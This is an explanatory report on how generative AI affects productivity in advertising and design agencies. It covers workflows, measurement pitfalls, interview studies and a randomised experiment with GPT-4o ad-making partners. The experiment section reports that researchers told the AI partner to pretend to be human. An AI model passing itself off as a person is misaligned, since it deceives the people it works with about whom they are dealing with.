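# Generative AI and productivity in advertising and design, from single workplaces to whole organisations

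## How agencies work and how their productivity is measured

Advertising agencies plan, write, design and produce advertisements for client companies. Design agencies design packaging, logos and the general look of a brand. Nearly nine in ten marketing agencies use generative AI or AI agents to create and deliver their work, according to Forrester's *The Cost Of AI Productivity Is Less Creativity*. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written instruction (a prompt) or an example.

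Some staff report that AI saves them a great deal of time. Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people at agencies in the United States and Canada for *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation*. One was a creative director whose agency makes the recorded messages and advertisements played in grocery shops and pharmacies. The director said that the agency had made AI copies of the shops' usual voices, and that a job that once took 14 to 21 days now took two or three. The agency already did half of its work this way, according to the director.

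Yet most surveys of whole firms find much smaller gains, or none. In an opinion piece, the consultant Goupilleau suggests that agencies spend the saved time on client service at existing rates, so their margins do not rise. Other explanations are possible, and some do not assume that the saved time is lost. The creative director was describing how many days a job takes, while a firm's accounts show revenue, costs and staff. Following a job through an agency helps explain how the first can change so much and the second so little.

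### A campaign from brief to delivery

A campaign begins when the client sends the agency a brief, a document that sets out what the client wants to advertise, to whom and why. Burgoyne's *How the Agency Works* describes the next steps in a small agency. After research on the brand, the agency writes its own creative brief, holds a start-up meeting and begins to develop ideas. It then creates the advertisement, schedules the media space, produces the finished material and bills the client. The account team, which deals with the client, manages the project jointly with a "traffic" department, which keeps work moving between the people who do it.

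Clients often use generative AI before the agency starts work. Nadja Bellan-White, who heads the agency M&C Saatchi in North America, estimated in October 2026 that clients had used AI to write 85% of the briefs they sent her agency. Some ran to hundreds of pages, according to *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat* (Bradley, 2026). The 85% figure is one executive's estimate, but a survey of a broader group by the advertising technology company Basis Technologies found that 56.4% of marketers and agencies use AI to develop strategy, media plans or creative briefs. Clients who save hours by writing a brief with AI can add hours to the time the agency spends reading it.

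At the concept stage, a copywriter and an art director develop ideas, and a creative director chooses among them. AI can produce hundreds of ideas and can make storyboards in seconds, according to EMARKETER's *For Ogilvy, AI is a creative tool, not the creative* (2026). Someone still has to read the ideas. A creative director whom Clarke and Joffe interviewed treats ChatGPT like a junior writer who produces a lot of copy by brute force. The director gives it feedback, picks out a few words and phrases, and rewrites the rest.

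The account executive then takes the idea to the client for approval. AI images help here because they look more finished than a sketch, and one art director told Clarke and Joffe that clients want to see exactly what the agency has in mind. An executive creative director said in the 2024 interviews that the team often used AI images in pitches to clients but had never shown one to the public. Some clients accept AI for concepts but refuse it in the finished work.

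Production is making the finished material, as distinct from devising the idea. Photographers, voice artists, retouchers and studio artists do much of it, and many of them work for outside suppliers. In *The State of GenAI Adoption 2025*, a survey by the 4As, the American agencies' trade body, 69% of agencies pointed to possible efficiencies and cost savings, particularly in production, up from 13% a year earlier. These are expectations, not measured savings. An art director told Clarke and Joffe that AI in the image editor Photoshop allowed better retouching "without extra weeks or extra people", but also that it turned cotton flowers into sludge. Checking, correcting and adapting AI output until colleagues and the client will accept it is repair work, and it uses up some of the time saved.

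The next step is adaptation, which turns one advertisement into dozens of versions for different screens, audiences, languages and places. This work is repetitive, and some clients now do it themselves. In *Marketing's upper middle embraces AI creative production*, Bradley (2026) found that a five-person in-house marketing team at the hotel company Wyndham uses AI to make many versions of advertisements from real pictures of the company's hotels.

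Lawyers or compliance staff check the claims, sometimes at the end and sometimes much earlier. The marketing office at Loyola University New Orleans does not begin layout or production until all the approvers, who can include a dean, the provost and the legal department, have approved the text. A faster layout tool would not shorten that wait. Legal risk can also prevent the use of AI for some tasks. *More Ads Than Answers* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the senior director of creative at BetMGM, a betting company, as saying "You can't hold AI accountable," and reports that the company uses AI for images and video but not for anything that shows betting odds.

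The staff who worked on a job and the client sign it off before delivery, and earlier stages need signatures too. AdSubculture's *Agency Basics* lists three signatures for an internal presentation, five for a presentation outside the agency, seven for the first round of production, seven for revisions and eight for final release. A job with one round of revisions therefore needs 30 signatures. Each may take a day or two to get, even if signing takes only a minute.

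### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Hours on a task are the working time people spend on it. Turnaround time is the calendar time from the client's request to delivery of the approved work, including waiting. The cost of a job is what the agency spends on wages, outside suppliers and software for it. What the client pays is separate and depends on whether the contract sets a fee for hours or for finished pieces. Revenue per employee is a firm's yearly revenue divided by its headcount. Labour productivity is output, adjusted for price changes, per hour worked.

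An invented example shows how differently hours, turnaround and cost can change. An agency makes a radio advertisement. Its staff work on it for 40 hours, one person at a time, which takes five working days. The job spends another 15 days waiting, ten for a busy voice artist and five for approvals. Staff time costs $100 an hour, and the voice artist and studio cost $2,000. The agency then tries two ways of using AI, each of which costs $200 in software. It can replace the voice artist with an AI voice, or keep the artist and use AI to halve the staff's work.

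| | Before AI | AI voice replaces the artist | AI halves staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Days of work | 5 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Days of waiting | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Turnaround in working days | 20 | 9.75 | 17.5 |
| Cost of the job | $6,000 | $4,000 | $4,200 |

Using an AI voice cuts turnaround by more than half but staff hours by only 5%. When AI halves staff hours instead, the client gets the advertisement only two and a half days sooner. Costs are almost the same in both cases, but with the AI voice, most of the saving comes from not paying a voice artist.

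The shop announcements may resemble the AI voice column. The creative director gave Clarke and Joffe the turnaround times before and after, but did not compare staff hours. The director also said that each shop's voice usually belonged to one person. Waiting for that person could account for much of the 14 to 21 days, in which case the agency's own staff may have saved little work.

When AI saves hours, the effect on revenue per employee and labour productivity depends on how much work the agency then sells and at what price. Suppose the agency has ten employees who together work 16,000 hours a year and make 400 of these advertisements, which sell for $8,000 each. Revenue is $3.2 million, or $320,000 per employee. AI then halves the hours each advertisement takes. If clients order no more work and staff spend the free time on extra drafts and failed pitches, the agency still makes 400 advertisements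 in 16,000 hours, and neither measure changes. If it sells 800 advertisements at the old price, both measures double. If it sells 800 at half the price, revenue per employee stays at $320,000 but labour productivity doubles, provided that statisticians account for the lower price.

Larger claims need the same caution. *AI can do in minutes what marketing teams spent weeks on* (Birchall, 2026) describes a team that saved 5,000 hours a month, which is the working time of about 31 people at 160 hours each. If nobody leaves and the team produces nothing more of value, its employer's output per hour will not change.

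Statisticians prefer to measure labour productivity per hour rather than per worker, because headcount misses changes in how long people work. The OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* recommends counting all hours actually worked, "whether paid or not". An agency whose staff stop working unpaid evenings therefore becomes more productive by this measure, though its payroll and revenue stay the same. Labour productivity also does not isolate what workers contribute. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) lists new technology, management and purchased services among the many influences on it. An agency that dismisses its retouchers and buys retouching from another firm can raise its output per hour without anyone retouching faster. Total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs together, including equipment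 and purchased services, is meant to account for this, but it requires much more data.

### From the task to the economy

A description of a saving should also state the level at which it occurs. A task is a single piece of work, such as removing a shadow from a photograph. A job is everything the agency does to meet one request from a client. A workplace is a team or office, and a firm may have one workplace or hundreds. An industry is all the firms in the same line of business, and the economy is all industries together. A saving on a task or job, or within a workplace, is a local gain. An organisation-wide gain is a rise in what a whole firm produces from its total labour and other inputs.

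Industry figures are of little help so far in measuring generative AI's effect on agency productivity. The June 2026 version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* ends in 2022, before most agencies had begun to use generative AI. It shows that output per hour at US advertising agencies rose by more than 9% in both 2020 and 2021, then fell by 7% in 2022. Swings of that size would make it hard to detect a gain of a few per cent from any single cause.

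Data on hours worked are available for later years, but they cover a wider group of firms that includes public relations and media buying. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* shows that hours in advertising and related services barely changed from 2022 to 2024, then fell by 7.4% in 2025. AI may have contributed to the fall, but hours also fall when firms lose business, and without a matching figure for output there is no way to tell whether it did.

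In this field, "local" can also describe how efficiency comes about, as well as where it is measured. Clarke and Joffe write that "efficiency is accomplished locally," meaning that people in a particular setting bring it about using what they know of their craft, colleagues and client. It does not come with the software. For example, somebody had to make sure that the artificial shop voices paused and breathed in the right places, and a copywriter working for a grocery chain had to know which phrases its lawyers would reject.

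A gain can be local in one of these senses and not the other. A firm might save time in all its offices even if each office had to work out for itself how to use the tool. A single designer might save an hour with a button that would work equally well for anybody. If Clarke and Joffe are right about most agency work, buying the software that succeeded in one office will not be enough to repeat the saving in the next. Cui, Yuan and Liu (2025) note in *Exploring the Integration of Generative AI in Advertising Agencies* that creative professionals may also resist a technology that disrupts how they work. Interviews are good evidence of the local effort, but they cannot show how many hours it takes or what share of the saving it uses up.

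### Why creative output is hard to count

Measuring productivity requires a measure of output, and advertising has no obvious one. If an agency uses AI to turn one photograph into 200 banners, it has made 200 files, but the client may have got much the same campaign that it used to get from 20. Statisticians usually adjust the industry's sales for price changes instead of counting pieces. This is difficult because hardly any two advertisements are alike, so there is no standard one whose price they can follow from year to year.

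The value of an advertisement also depends on what buyers do after they see it. Rebecca Dibb-Simkin, now marketing chief at the British energy supplier Octopus Energy, told Birchall about a presentation she gave early in her career to clients on how effective their Yellow Pages advertisements had been. One man called it the worst thing he had seen in 50 years with the business. He wanted to know how much business the advertisements had brought in. Campaign reports that used to take marketing teams weeks now take minutes with AI, and Birchall observes that they prove very little once anyone can generate them.

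Making twice as many advertisements per hour does not necessarily double anything that an agency's clients care about. Forrester warns that agencies which put efficiency ahead of effectiveness endanger the originality that makes a brand stand out. It is hard to tell from sales whether this happens, because sales also depend on prices, the season and what competitors do. An advertisement that works may also simply take customers from a rival, which benefits the client but may add nothing to the output of the economy.

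## Interviews at twelve North American agencies

Most of what researchers know about how agency staff save time with AI comes from what staff report. Clarke and Joffe interviewed 17 people by video call between April and August 2024, for about 20 minutes to an hour each. They worked at 12 agencies, ranging from 50 employees to more than 75,000, and eleven were creative directors or art directors. The interviewees already used AI in their work, so their accounts offer little evidence about colleagues who tried the tools and gave up. Clarke is an independent researcher, and Joffe works for Google, which sells generative AI.

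Clarke and Joffe draw on ethnomethodology, the study of how people produce order in everyday activity, which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel set out in the 1960s. In a bus queue, for example, nobody tells people where to stand, but each newcomer works out where the end is, and a cough or a look is usually enough to deal with anyone who pushes in. Garfinkel's followers look for the same sort of effort in offices. With AI, they might ask how a copywriter gets a usable paragraph out of ChatGPT and makes it pass as proper agency work. This approach can help researchers find effort that timesheets don't record. Clarke and Joffe do not claim that their findings hold for agencies in general.

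### Giving the tool a role

Clarke and Joffe describe prompting as a kind of delegation, in which staff decide what sort of colleague the tool should imitate. One art director begins by telling ChatGPT to be a 35-year-old professional pharmaceutical writer and gives it a document in the style he wants. A researcher who analyses messages to customer support treats the tool like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst". She tells it to go through a spreadsheet line by line, sort the comments into five categories and list them. For storyboard scripts she prefers Claude, a rival to ChatGPT, because she finds it less businesslike.

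Users can also ask ChatGPT to play someone the agency has to please. The creative director who treats it as a junior writer sometimes tells it to be a marketing executive at the client and sometimes a consumer, because the two want different things. If the copy then sounds like someone trying too hard to be young, the director asks for something more professional.

Choosing a good role takes knowledge of the craft. An art director with a background in 3D design told Clarke and Joffe that when she wants a building with curves, she asks for the style of the architect Zaha Hadid. She said people who ask for a wavy building get a completely different result. Clarke and Joffe did not compare prompts with and without a role, so it is unclear whether giving the model a role, such as a 35-year-old, improves pharmaceutical copy. The style document and the architect's name probably matter more, because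 they give the model information about what the worker wants.

### Repairing the output

Repair requires staff to decide which parts of a job the tool should do, as well as to correct its mistakes. The art director whose cotton flowers turned to sludge kept using the AI in Photoshop, and over about a year she learned what to give it. She also learned which words in a prompt tend to cause which errors. The tool now saves her a lot of time on bad shadows, rips and perforations, though the time saved on each picture does not account for the time she spent learning.

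Some repairs require knowledge of the client. The copywriter who worked for a cautious grocery chain struggled through prompts and revisions for a promotional case study, looking for roundabout ways to say things because the chain's lawyers would object to almost any statement about the company. ChatGPT could imitate the chain's style, but it could not account for the lawyers' objections unless he told it what they would be.

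People who did not choose to use AI can also end up repairing its output. Most of the artists in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked generative AI and avoided it, but clients sometimes sent them AI images to work from. This may save the client time explaining an idea, but the artist may then have to spend time turning the image into something usable.

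In *To ChatGPT, or not to ChatGPT*, Osadchaya, Marder and colleagues (2024) interviewed 48 professionals in 13 countries who work on advertising and other brand communication. They describe an efficiency paradox in which AI writes routine text such as blog posts and product descriptions almost at once, but people then have to correct clumsy wording and invented facts, which may cancel out the gain. AI can also do indirect harm, such as leaks of confidential data or the embarrassment of publishing something false. Some interviewees had never used the tools, so part of the paradox is based on fears rather than experience.

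Subtracting the time spent on repairs from the time saved in drafting resolves much of the paradox. If a blog post takes two hours to write by hand and 15 minutes to produce with a prompt, AI saves time as long as the repairs take less than an hour and three quarters. Indirect losses are harder to include because they are rare and can be large. An agency that saves an hour on each of 200 posts, then spends 200 hours dealing with one false claim, has saved no time.

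The interviewees in both studies described repairs from memory. For *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice*, Matthews, Nairn and colleagues (2026) recorded repairs as they happened. Five design academics with industry experience had ten days to create a brand for an invented Scandinavian breakfast cereal, including a logo, packaging, posters and a short video advertisement. The participants recorded their screens and talked through what they were doing. One produced mood boards, a competitor analysis and descriptions of likely customers in about 15 minutes, and said the same work would normally take "an intern a day". But an attempt to add a simple halo to a logo took more than 15 minutes, and the participant gave up and accepted a worse version.

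Other repairs depended on recognising what the brief required. One participant asked for grain-coloured cereal and kept getting rainbow-coloured loops. Another had to correct copy that broke New Zealand's health regulations because the system had interpreted "Zero" in the grain's name as zero calories.

The participants had to try AI on everything before they did any work by hand, so they probably met more failures than designers who can choose when to use it. But they also accepted work that they thought would not normally pass an internal review. Some of the time they saved therefore came from accepting lower quality, which a record of hours would not show. Cui and colleagues' model of how agencies work with image generators includes a separate checking stage between creating material with AI and carrying out the campaign.

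### Templates that clients will trust

Agencies can avoid some of this work by saving the prompts and other materials behind a voice or picture style that a client likes, then using them again. Clarke and Joffe call this "templatizing trust", because the template has to save labour and also reassure clients, who worry about handing their brand to outsiders. One art director said that showing clients AI images early gives them more trust.

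An executive creative director described a template the agency made for a client that sold a consumer product and did not want to hold a photo shoot every month. The agency gave the client a set of starting images, prompts to go with them and an automated sequence of steps for Photoshop and Firefly, Adobe's image generator. The client's own designers could then make new pictures each month.

### The shop voices

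The largest saving in the interviews, from the AI copies of shop voices, also came from a template. Many brands that advertise in the shops choose to have their messages read in the shop's usual voice. Shoppers already know the voice, so the message sounds more like a suggestion than an advertisement. The agency began experimenting with AI copies about a year and a half before the interview and later copied the voices of all its retail clients.

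The agency's turnaround fell from between 14 and 21 days to two or three, a cut of between 79% and 90%, but only for half of its work. If all jobs used to take 17.5 days on average, and half now take 2.5 days while the rest take as long as before, the average across all jobs is now 10 days, a cut of 43%.

The creative director also said that the whole process "now takes about an hour", though it is unclear whether this meant copying a voice or making an advertisement with it. If it meant making an advertisement, nearly all of the remaining two or three days must be spent on other work, most likely writing, checking and approval, and faster voice software would make little further difference.

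The saving depended on several things besides the software:

- Each shop had a stable voice that the client had already accepted, so nobody had to choose a new one or argue for it.
- The agency needed good recordings of that voice and permission to copy it. Clarke and Joffe do not report whether the voice artists agreed or received any payment.
- Clients had to accept AI in the finished work. Had they allowed it only for concepts, the agency could not have played the messages in shops.
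- The messages had to be similar enough for one method to work on all of them, and there had to be enough orders to repay the experiments.
- Staff had to be able to judge the result, which meant knowing what each shop was supposed to sound like.

### Can the saving travel?

Another agency could buy the same software and save nothing, because it lacks the shops. Clarke and Joffe have such cases in mind when they call efficiency a local accomplishment. A copywriter who moves from the grocery chain to a sports brand still writes good prompts, but has to relearn what the lawyers will allow and what the new team considers good enough.

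Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, found a similar problem in interviews with 15 professionals who used AI often, among them a graphic designer, a graphic artist and an animator. Software companies try to supply the missing knowledge by giving models more documents, past conversations and calendar entries, but much of what mattered to the users was not in any document. One wanted tools that "act in the same way that I act". Moss and colleagues conclude that tools that miss this kind of context create extra work and may limit efficiency gains, although the study did not measure the size of either effect.

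People can write some of this knowledge down, however, in templates, for example. The agency with the shop voices repeated its method for all the retailers. The image kit went further by letting people in another company use prompts they had not written. Clarke and Joffe suggest that an agency and its client could also agree on a list of rules for a brand, including the legal department's limits, and have AI check each piece of work against it. With such a list, the copywriter for the grocery chain might have known before the first draft what he could not say.

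Clarke and Joffe nevertheless doubt that a template can do everything, because no set of instructions covers every case. A designer who uses the image kit still has to decide whether a new picture suits the brand, but that decision takes far less time than a photo shoot, so the kit still saves time. A template probably works best on the next job for the same client. For a client with a different voice, lawyers and taste, the agency would have to redo much of the preparation.

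A whole firm can also learn from one person's experiments. Cui's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Creating with algorithms*, draws on 13 months inside a Chinese advertising agency and on interviews at four creative firms. Cui identifies two ways this learning happens. Roughly, colleagues see that something works ("performance revelation"), and the firm then makes it standard practice ("institutional codification"). But Cui also describes an "efficiency-visibility trap", in which work that visibly goes faster comes to seem less valuable.

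Staff who fear this have a reason to keep their methods to themselves. Rousseau and Baillargeon's *Entre promesses et prudence* surveyed 562 people at creative agencies in Québec between April and June 2024. Most had taught themselves to use AI, by trial and error or from informal talks with colleagues, and 85% wanted their agency to set clear rules for it. They were fairly open about AI with colleagues, but 56% never or rarely told clients they used it, and one manager had met clients who wanted to pay less because of it. An agency would find it hard to give a client an image kit while hiding its use of AI from that client.

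### From one task to a whole production

A saving on one task can look much smaller as part of a longer job. Chu, Baxter and Liu (2025), in *Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on Artistic Innovation Routines*, studied a Chinese company that produces stage shows. Like an advertising agency, it relies on large creative teams and tailors its work to the people who pay for it. The company began using generative AI widely in March 2023, and Chu and colleagues interviewed staff and observed 14 management meetings that year.

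A designer of moving images for the stage estimated that AI raised productivity by 10% in writing the story, 70% in making concept images and 5% in producing the finished video. The table applies these estimates to invented hours for a job in which the video takes most of the time.

| Step | Estimated gain in output per hour | Hours before AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the story | 10% | 44 | 40 |
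| Concept images | 70% | 51 | 30 |
| Finished video | 5% | 210 | 200 |
| Whole job | 13% | 305 | 270 |

The designer could truthfully report a gain of 70%, while a manager looking at the whole job would find 13%. Chu and colleagues call this unevenness a "routine productivity imbalance". The estimates are also only impressions. Another member of staff estimated a roughly tenfold gain in the creation phase.

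Some of the benefit came from changes to meetings rather than from faster work on single tasks. Before the company used AI, senior staff would discuss an idea in a meeting, and designers would then spend days or weeks drawing it, by which time the senior staff had sometimes forgotten the idea or changed their minds. With AI, designers could make pictures during the meeting. Producers also began to invite technicians to design meetings, because the technicians could now see what the designers meant and immediately point out what was unrealistic.

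In one meeting, a picture of a stage with a shallow pond led the team to discuss whether the floor could still hold a video screen and how to arrange the electricity around the water. A team gains this kind of advantage by changing who attends a meeting and what they do there, which makes it a local accomplishment in Clarke and Joffe's sense. The advantage does not guarantee a faster decision, and the people at this meeting had to rush off to others before settling anything.

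Even when a whole business gets more done, it may not make more money. In *Generative AI in the creative sector*, a pilot study at Massey University, Carter, Foster and colleagues interviewed ten creative practitioners in New Zealand in late 2025, in fields ranging from film and music to graphic design. The practitioners most often used AI for administrative tasks such as managing a diary or summarising a meeting. Much of this was low-value work that they could not have billed to anyone. Saving an hour of it frees time for something else, but does not reduce the wage bill or bring in a fee.

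Some freelancers who used to spend five days on one job now did a job a day. One interviewee's firm had record output and revenue, but its profits were largely unchanged. Carter and colleagues conclude that AI saved time but not money, and give the cost of the tools as one reason. Interviewees also described tight budgets and demands for faster work that predated generative AI, so the tools may not be the main cause of the flat profits.

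### Small samples, remembered times and old tools

Clarke and Joffe's 17 interviews can show that a saving like the one from the shop voices is possible, but not how common it is. Rousseau and Baillargeon's survey, from the same months of 2024, suggests that such a saving was unusual. In it, 73% of the Québec agency staff said that AI improved their productivity, but 63% used it twice a week or less. The most common uses were translation and writing emails or notes. Saving an hour twice a week frees 5% of a 40-hour week. Production staff used AI little, even though vendors promised that it would speed up their work.

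The before and after times for the shop voices come from one person's memory, and Clarke and Joffe do not report checking them against the agency's records. A modest error would not change the conclusion. If the turnaround actually fell from ten days to four, the cut would still be 60%. People giving such accounts may also not be timing the whole job, which is a larger problem. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, people who found AI faster usually meant that they reached a usable draft or set of options sooner. The creative director's figures cover the full turnaround, so they are better evidence than a remark about how quickly ChatGPT writes.

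Clarke and Joffe also interviewed only agency staff, so their reports of lawyers' objections and clients' worries are second-hand. No voice artists described what they had lost because of the new method.

AI has improved greatly since these interviews, so the liquefied cotton flowers of 2024 and the Chinese designers' complaints in 2023 about 3D models and video are poor evidence of what designers have to repair now. In more recent interviews, people still describe a need to check AI's output and choose from it. *Inteligencia artificial generativa y liderazgo en agencias de publicidad* (Antolín-Prieto and Ruiz-Lacaci, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 creative directors in Spain in December 2025 and January 2026. The directors used AI to explore alternatives, make more versions and present them better, but they still defined the idea and made the strategic decisions themselves. In New Zealand,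 one of the ten Massey interviewees complained, "I waste time fixing things", and all ten wanted a person to check anything meant for a client or the public.

Better tools should reduce the correction each piece of work needs, but they also make it easy to produce more pieces. At the Chinese show company, a designer who used to prepare three to five series of concept images for a director could make 100 in a couple of days. Even if each series needs less correction than it did in 2023, a director who looks at all 100 will take longer to choose.

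## A randomised experiment in making advertisements

Randomised experiments give a better measure of the time AI saves than reports from agency staff, who are comparing their work now with their memory of how they used to work. Researchers decide by lot who works with AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In an early example, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals took over writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Most of those with ChatGPT handed in its text unchanged or lightly edited, and they spent three minutes editing on average, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

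Those participants worked alone and only on text. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied teams that made advertisements with words and pictures. The researchers then paid to show a sample of these to the public. The teams worked in October 2024, a few months after Clarke and Joffe's interviews.

### The task and the shared workspace

Ju and Aral recruited members of the American public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each participant to work with either another participant or an AI agent, which is software that can take actions as well as answer questions. The final sample had 2,234 participants, of whom 976 worked with a person and 1,258 with an AI agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report, and the teams made 11,024 in total. Participants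 received $9 each and could win a $100 prize based on the number and quality of their advertisements.

Each participant's screen had a chat window on the right and the current advertisement on the left, with its picture, headline, main text and description. Partners could see each other's changes immediately. For the picture, they could use one of seven stock images from the think tank or generate a new one with DALL-E 3. When a team submitted an advertisement, the workspace cleared for the next one.

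Both kinds of team had the image generator and used it about equally often. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having an AI partner instead of a human one, not the effect of having AI versus having none.

The AI partner ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can process text and images. Every ten seconds, the software gave the model the current copy, the picture, the chat and a record of its previous actions, and prompted it to choose the next one. It could send a message, rewrite any of the text, choose or generate a picture, or wait. Only the human could submit the advertisement. Ju and Aral instructed the model to consult its partner before each action and to pretend to be human, but 94.5% of the people with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI. Only 57.4% of those with a human partner guessed correctly.

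### More advertisements per worker, fewer per team

Participants with an AI partner submitted an average of 5.78 advertisements each, compared with 3.85 for those with a human partner. Ju and Aral report this as a 50% gain per worker. But human pairs submitted an average of 7.62 advertisements together, so a person with an AI partner submitted 24% fewer than a human pair. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) analyses the same 1,258 human-AI teams and reports a total of 7,266 advertisements, which confirms the average of 5.78.

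The table shows what these averages mean for an employer. The last column applies to an employer who splits up a pair and gives each person an AI partner.

| | Two people together | One person with AI | Two people, each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements in 40 minutes | 7.62 | 5.78 | 11.55 |
| Working time | 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Working time per advertisement | 10.5 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
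| Time between finished advertisements | 5.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

Employers pay for working time, so they would usually care more about output per worker than output per team. Each advertisement takes 34% less working time with an AI partner than with a human one. Output per team matters when a client is in a hurry, because two people working together could deliver eight advertisements in 42 minutes, while one person with AI would need 55.

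A bigger difficulty is that the experiment did not include people working alone without AI, although many employers are choosing between one person with AI and one person without it. If one person alone could have made 5.78 advertisements in 40 minutes, the AI added nothing to output, and the whole 50% difference arose because working in pairs slowed people down. It may have slowed them considerably, because the two people shared one workspace, so they could make only one advertisement at a time, and both had to confirm it before submission. They were also strangers, and a copywriter and an art director who have worked together for years would probably waste less time.

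Ju and Aral acknowledge this gap and point to earlier experiments in which AI helped people who would otherwise have worked alone. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, for example, AI cut the time taken by 40%, which is equivalent to 67% more output per hour. But that figure comes from different tasks and cannot show how many advertisements a participant working alone would have made.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment that did include people working alone. In it, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real product development problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it, which supports Ju and Aral's view that AI can partly substitute for a second person. However, the experiment compared the quality of proposals, not how many a person could produce in a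 fixed time.

### Better text, worse pictures and more similar copy

Participants with an AI partner were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each of the headline, main text and description, so the extra advertisements did not come from people submitting half-finished ones.

Ju and Aral then asked another 1,168 Americans to rate realistic mock-ups of the advertisements on a seven-point scale. Human-AI teams scored 0.32 points higher than human pairs for text and 0.14 points lower for pictures. Both differences are small but statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The raters were equally likely to say they would click on either group's advertisements.

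GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, provided a second set of ratings. It rated the human-AI teams higher for text and likely clicks, but its ratings for pictures did not differ significantly between the groups. An agency that used this model to check its work would have missed the weaker pictures.

The image generator probably doesn't explain the weaker pictures, since both groups had it. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was poor at judging which pictures would attract attention, while two people could discuss the options until they found one they both liked. Newer models may not have this weakness.

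The copy from human-AI teams was also more alike than the copy from human pairs. To measure this, Ju and Aral used software that turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. They averaged the lists for each type of team, then calculated how far each advertisement lay from its group's average. The distance was 0.094 smaller for human-AI teams, against a baseline of about 0.30 in the same statistical model. The measure does not cover pictures. Human pairs left more of the text blank, which may have made their copy look more varied than it was.

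Someone who sees only one advertisement will not notice that it resembles hundreds of others. This similarity matters more to a client who wants several different ideas, or whose competitors use the same model.

### The test on X

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X for 20 days. They drew the sample evenly from both types of team and from the whole range of ratings, and divided it into 400 campaigns of five advertisements. Each campaign had its own set of American postal areas, so that audiences did not overlap. X displayed the advertisements about 4.9 million times, and people clicked on them 7,546 times. Tracking links recorded how long visitors spent looking at the think tank's report.

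The next table gives the main results. The first three rows compare human-AI teams with human pairs. The other rows show how results varied with the earlier ratings of text and pictures, whichever type of team made the advertisement.

| Comparison | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-AI teams: clicks per display | About 1% lower | No |
| Human-AI teams: cost per click | $0.12 higher | No |
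| Human-AI teams: viewing time | None | No |
| One more point for text: clicks per display | 3.5% higher | Yes |
| One more point for text: viewing time | 5.5% longer | Yes |
| One more point for pictures: cost per click | $0.18 lower | No |

The two types of team performed about equally well, though the test could have missed a modest difference. Given the margin of error, human-AI advertisements might have attracted from about 6% fewer clicks per display to 4% more. The link between text quality and viewing time is also fragile. It was significant when Ju and Aral first averaged the views of each advertisement, but not when they counted every view separately.

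Ju and Aral argue that better text had a benefit that does not show in the similar totals. They multiply the effect of an AI partner on text ratings by the link between text ratings and clicks, and estimate that the better text raised clicks per display by about 1%. The average advertisement got 1.4 clicks per 1,000 displays, so a million displays would get about 14 extra clicks on top of 1,400. The gain is uncertain because Ju and Aral did not randomise text quality. Teams that wrote better text may also have made advertisements better in other ways.

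They also write in their abstract that higher image quality improved the cost per click. This link was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it weakened slightly when the model included team type.

All these figures are averages per advertisement. A worker with AI made more advertisements of about the same effectiveness, but the extra ones may compete with one another for the same people's attention.

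### Instructions, small talk and delegation

Participants with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the copy but sent 56% more messages. Much of their typing had moved to the chat window, so the fall in edits overstates how much work the AI saved them.

Ju and Aral also used GPT-4o-mini to sort the messages by content. The share of messages about the task was 24% higher in human-AI teams than in human-only teams, and the share of social and emotional messages was 19% lower. A typical request to the AI was "Can you generate an image with a professional looking person at a desk?", while a typical message between humans was "Sorry for the delay! Had to grab coffee".

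Participants also delegated more of the writing to AI partners, which wrote an estimated 58% of the text, compared with 50% for human partners. The human figure must average 50%, because whatever one partner writes counts as delegated by the other.

Ju and Aral propose that task-focused messages and delegation help explain the differences in output, but they randomised only the type of partner. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI partner leads people to send more instructions and delegate more of the writing. It is much weaker evidence that these habits improve the results, because participants chose how to talk to the AI and how much to delegate. People who are good at advertising, or more interested in the task, may also give better instructions.

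The correlations do not explain the 50% gain. Among people with AI partners, those who delegated more submitted fewer advertisements, on average 0.14 fewer for every extra ten percentage points of the text that the AI wrote. Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged. The heavy delegators' text got higher ratings but was more similar to everyone else's.

Task-focused messages explain little more of the gap between the two groups, which was almost two advertisements. In human-AI teams, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of these messages was associated with about 0.05 more advertisements per person. The abstract's statement that such communication "produced higher productivity" is too strong for a correlation of this size.

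In human pairs, by contrast, the same increase in task-focused messages was associated with 0.42 fewer advertisements per person, while friendly conversation was associated with more advertisements. Rapport may help two people coordinate, as Ju and Aral suggest, or pairs who were already working well may have had more time to chat. A simpler explanation for the 50% gain is that people with an AI partner didn't have to wait for another person to agree.

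### Experiments with professional designers and writers

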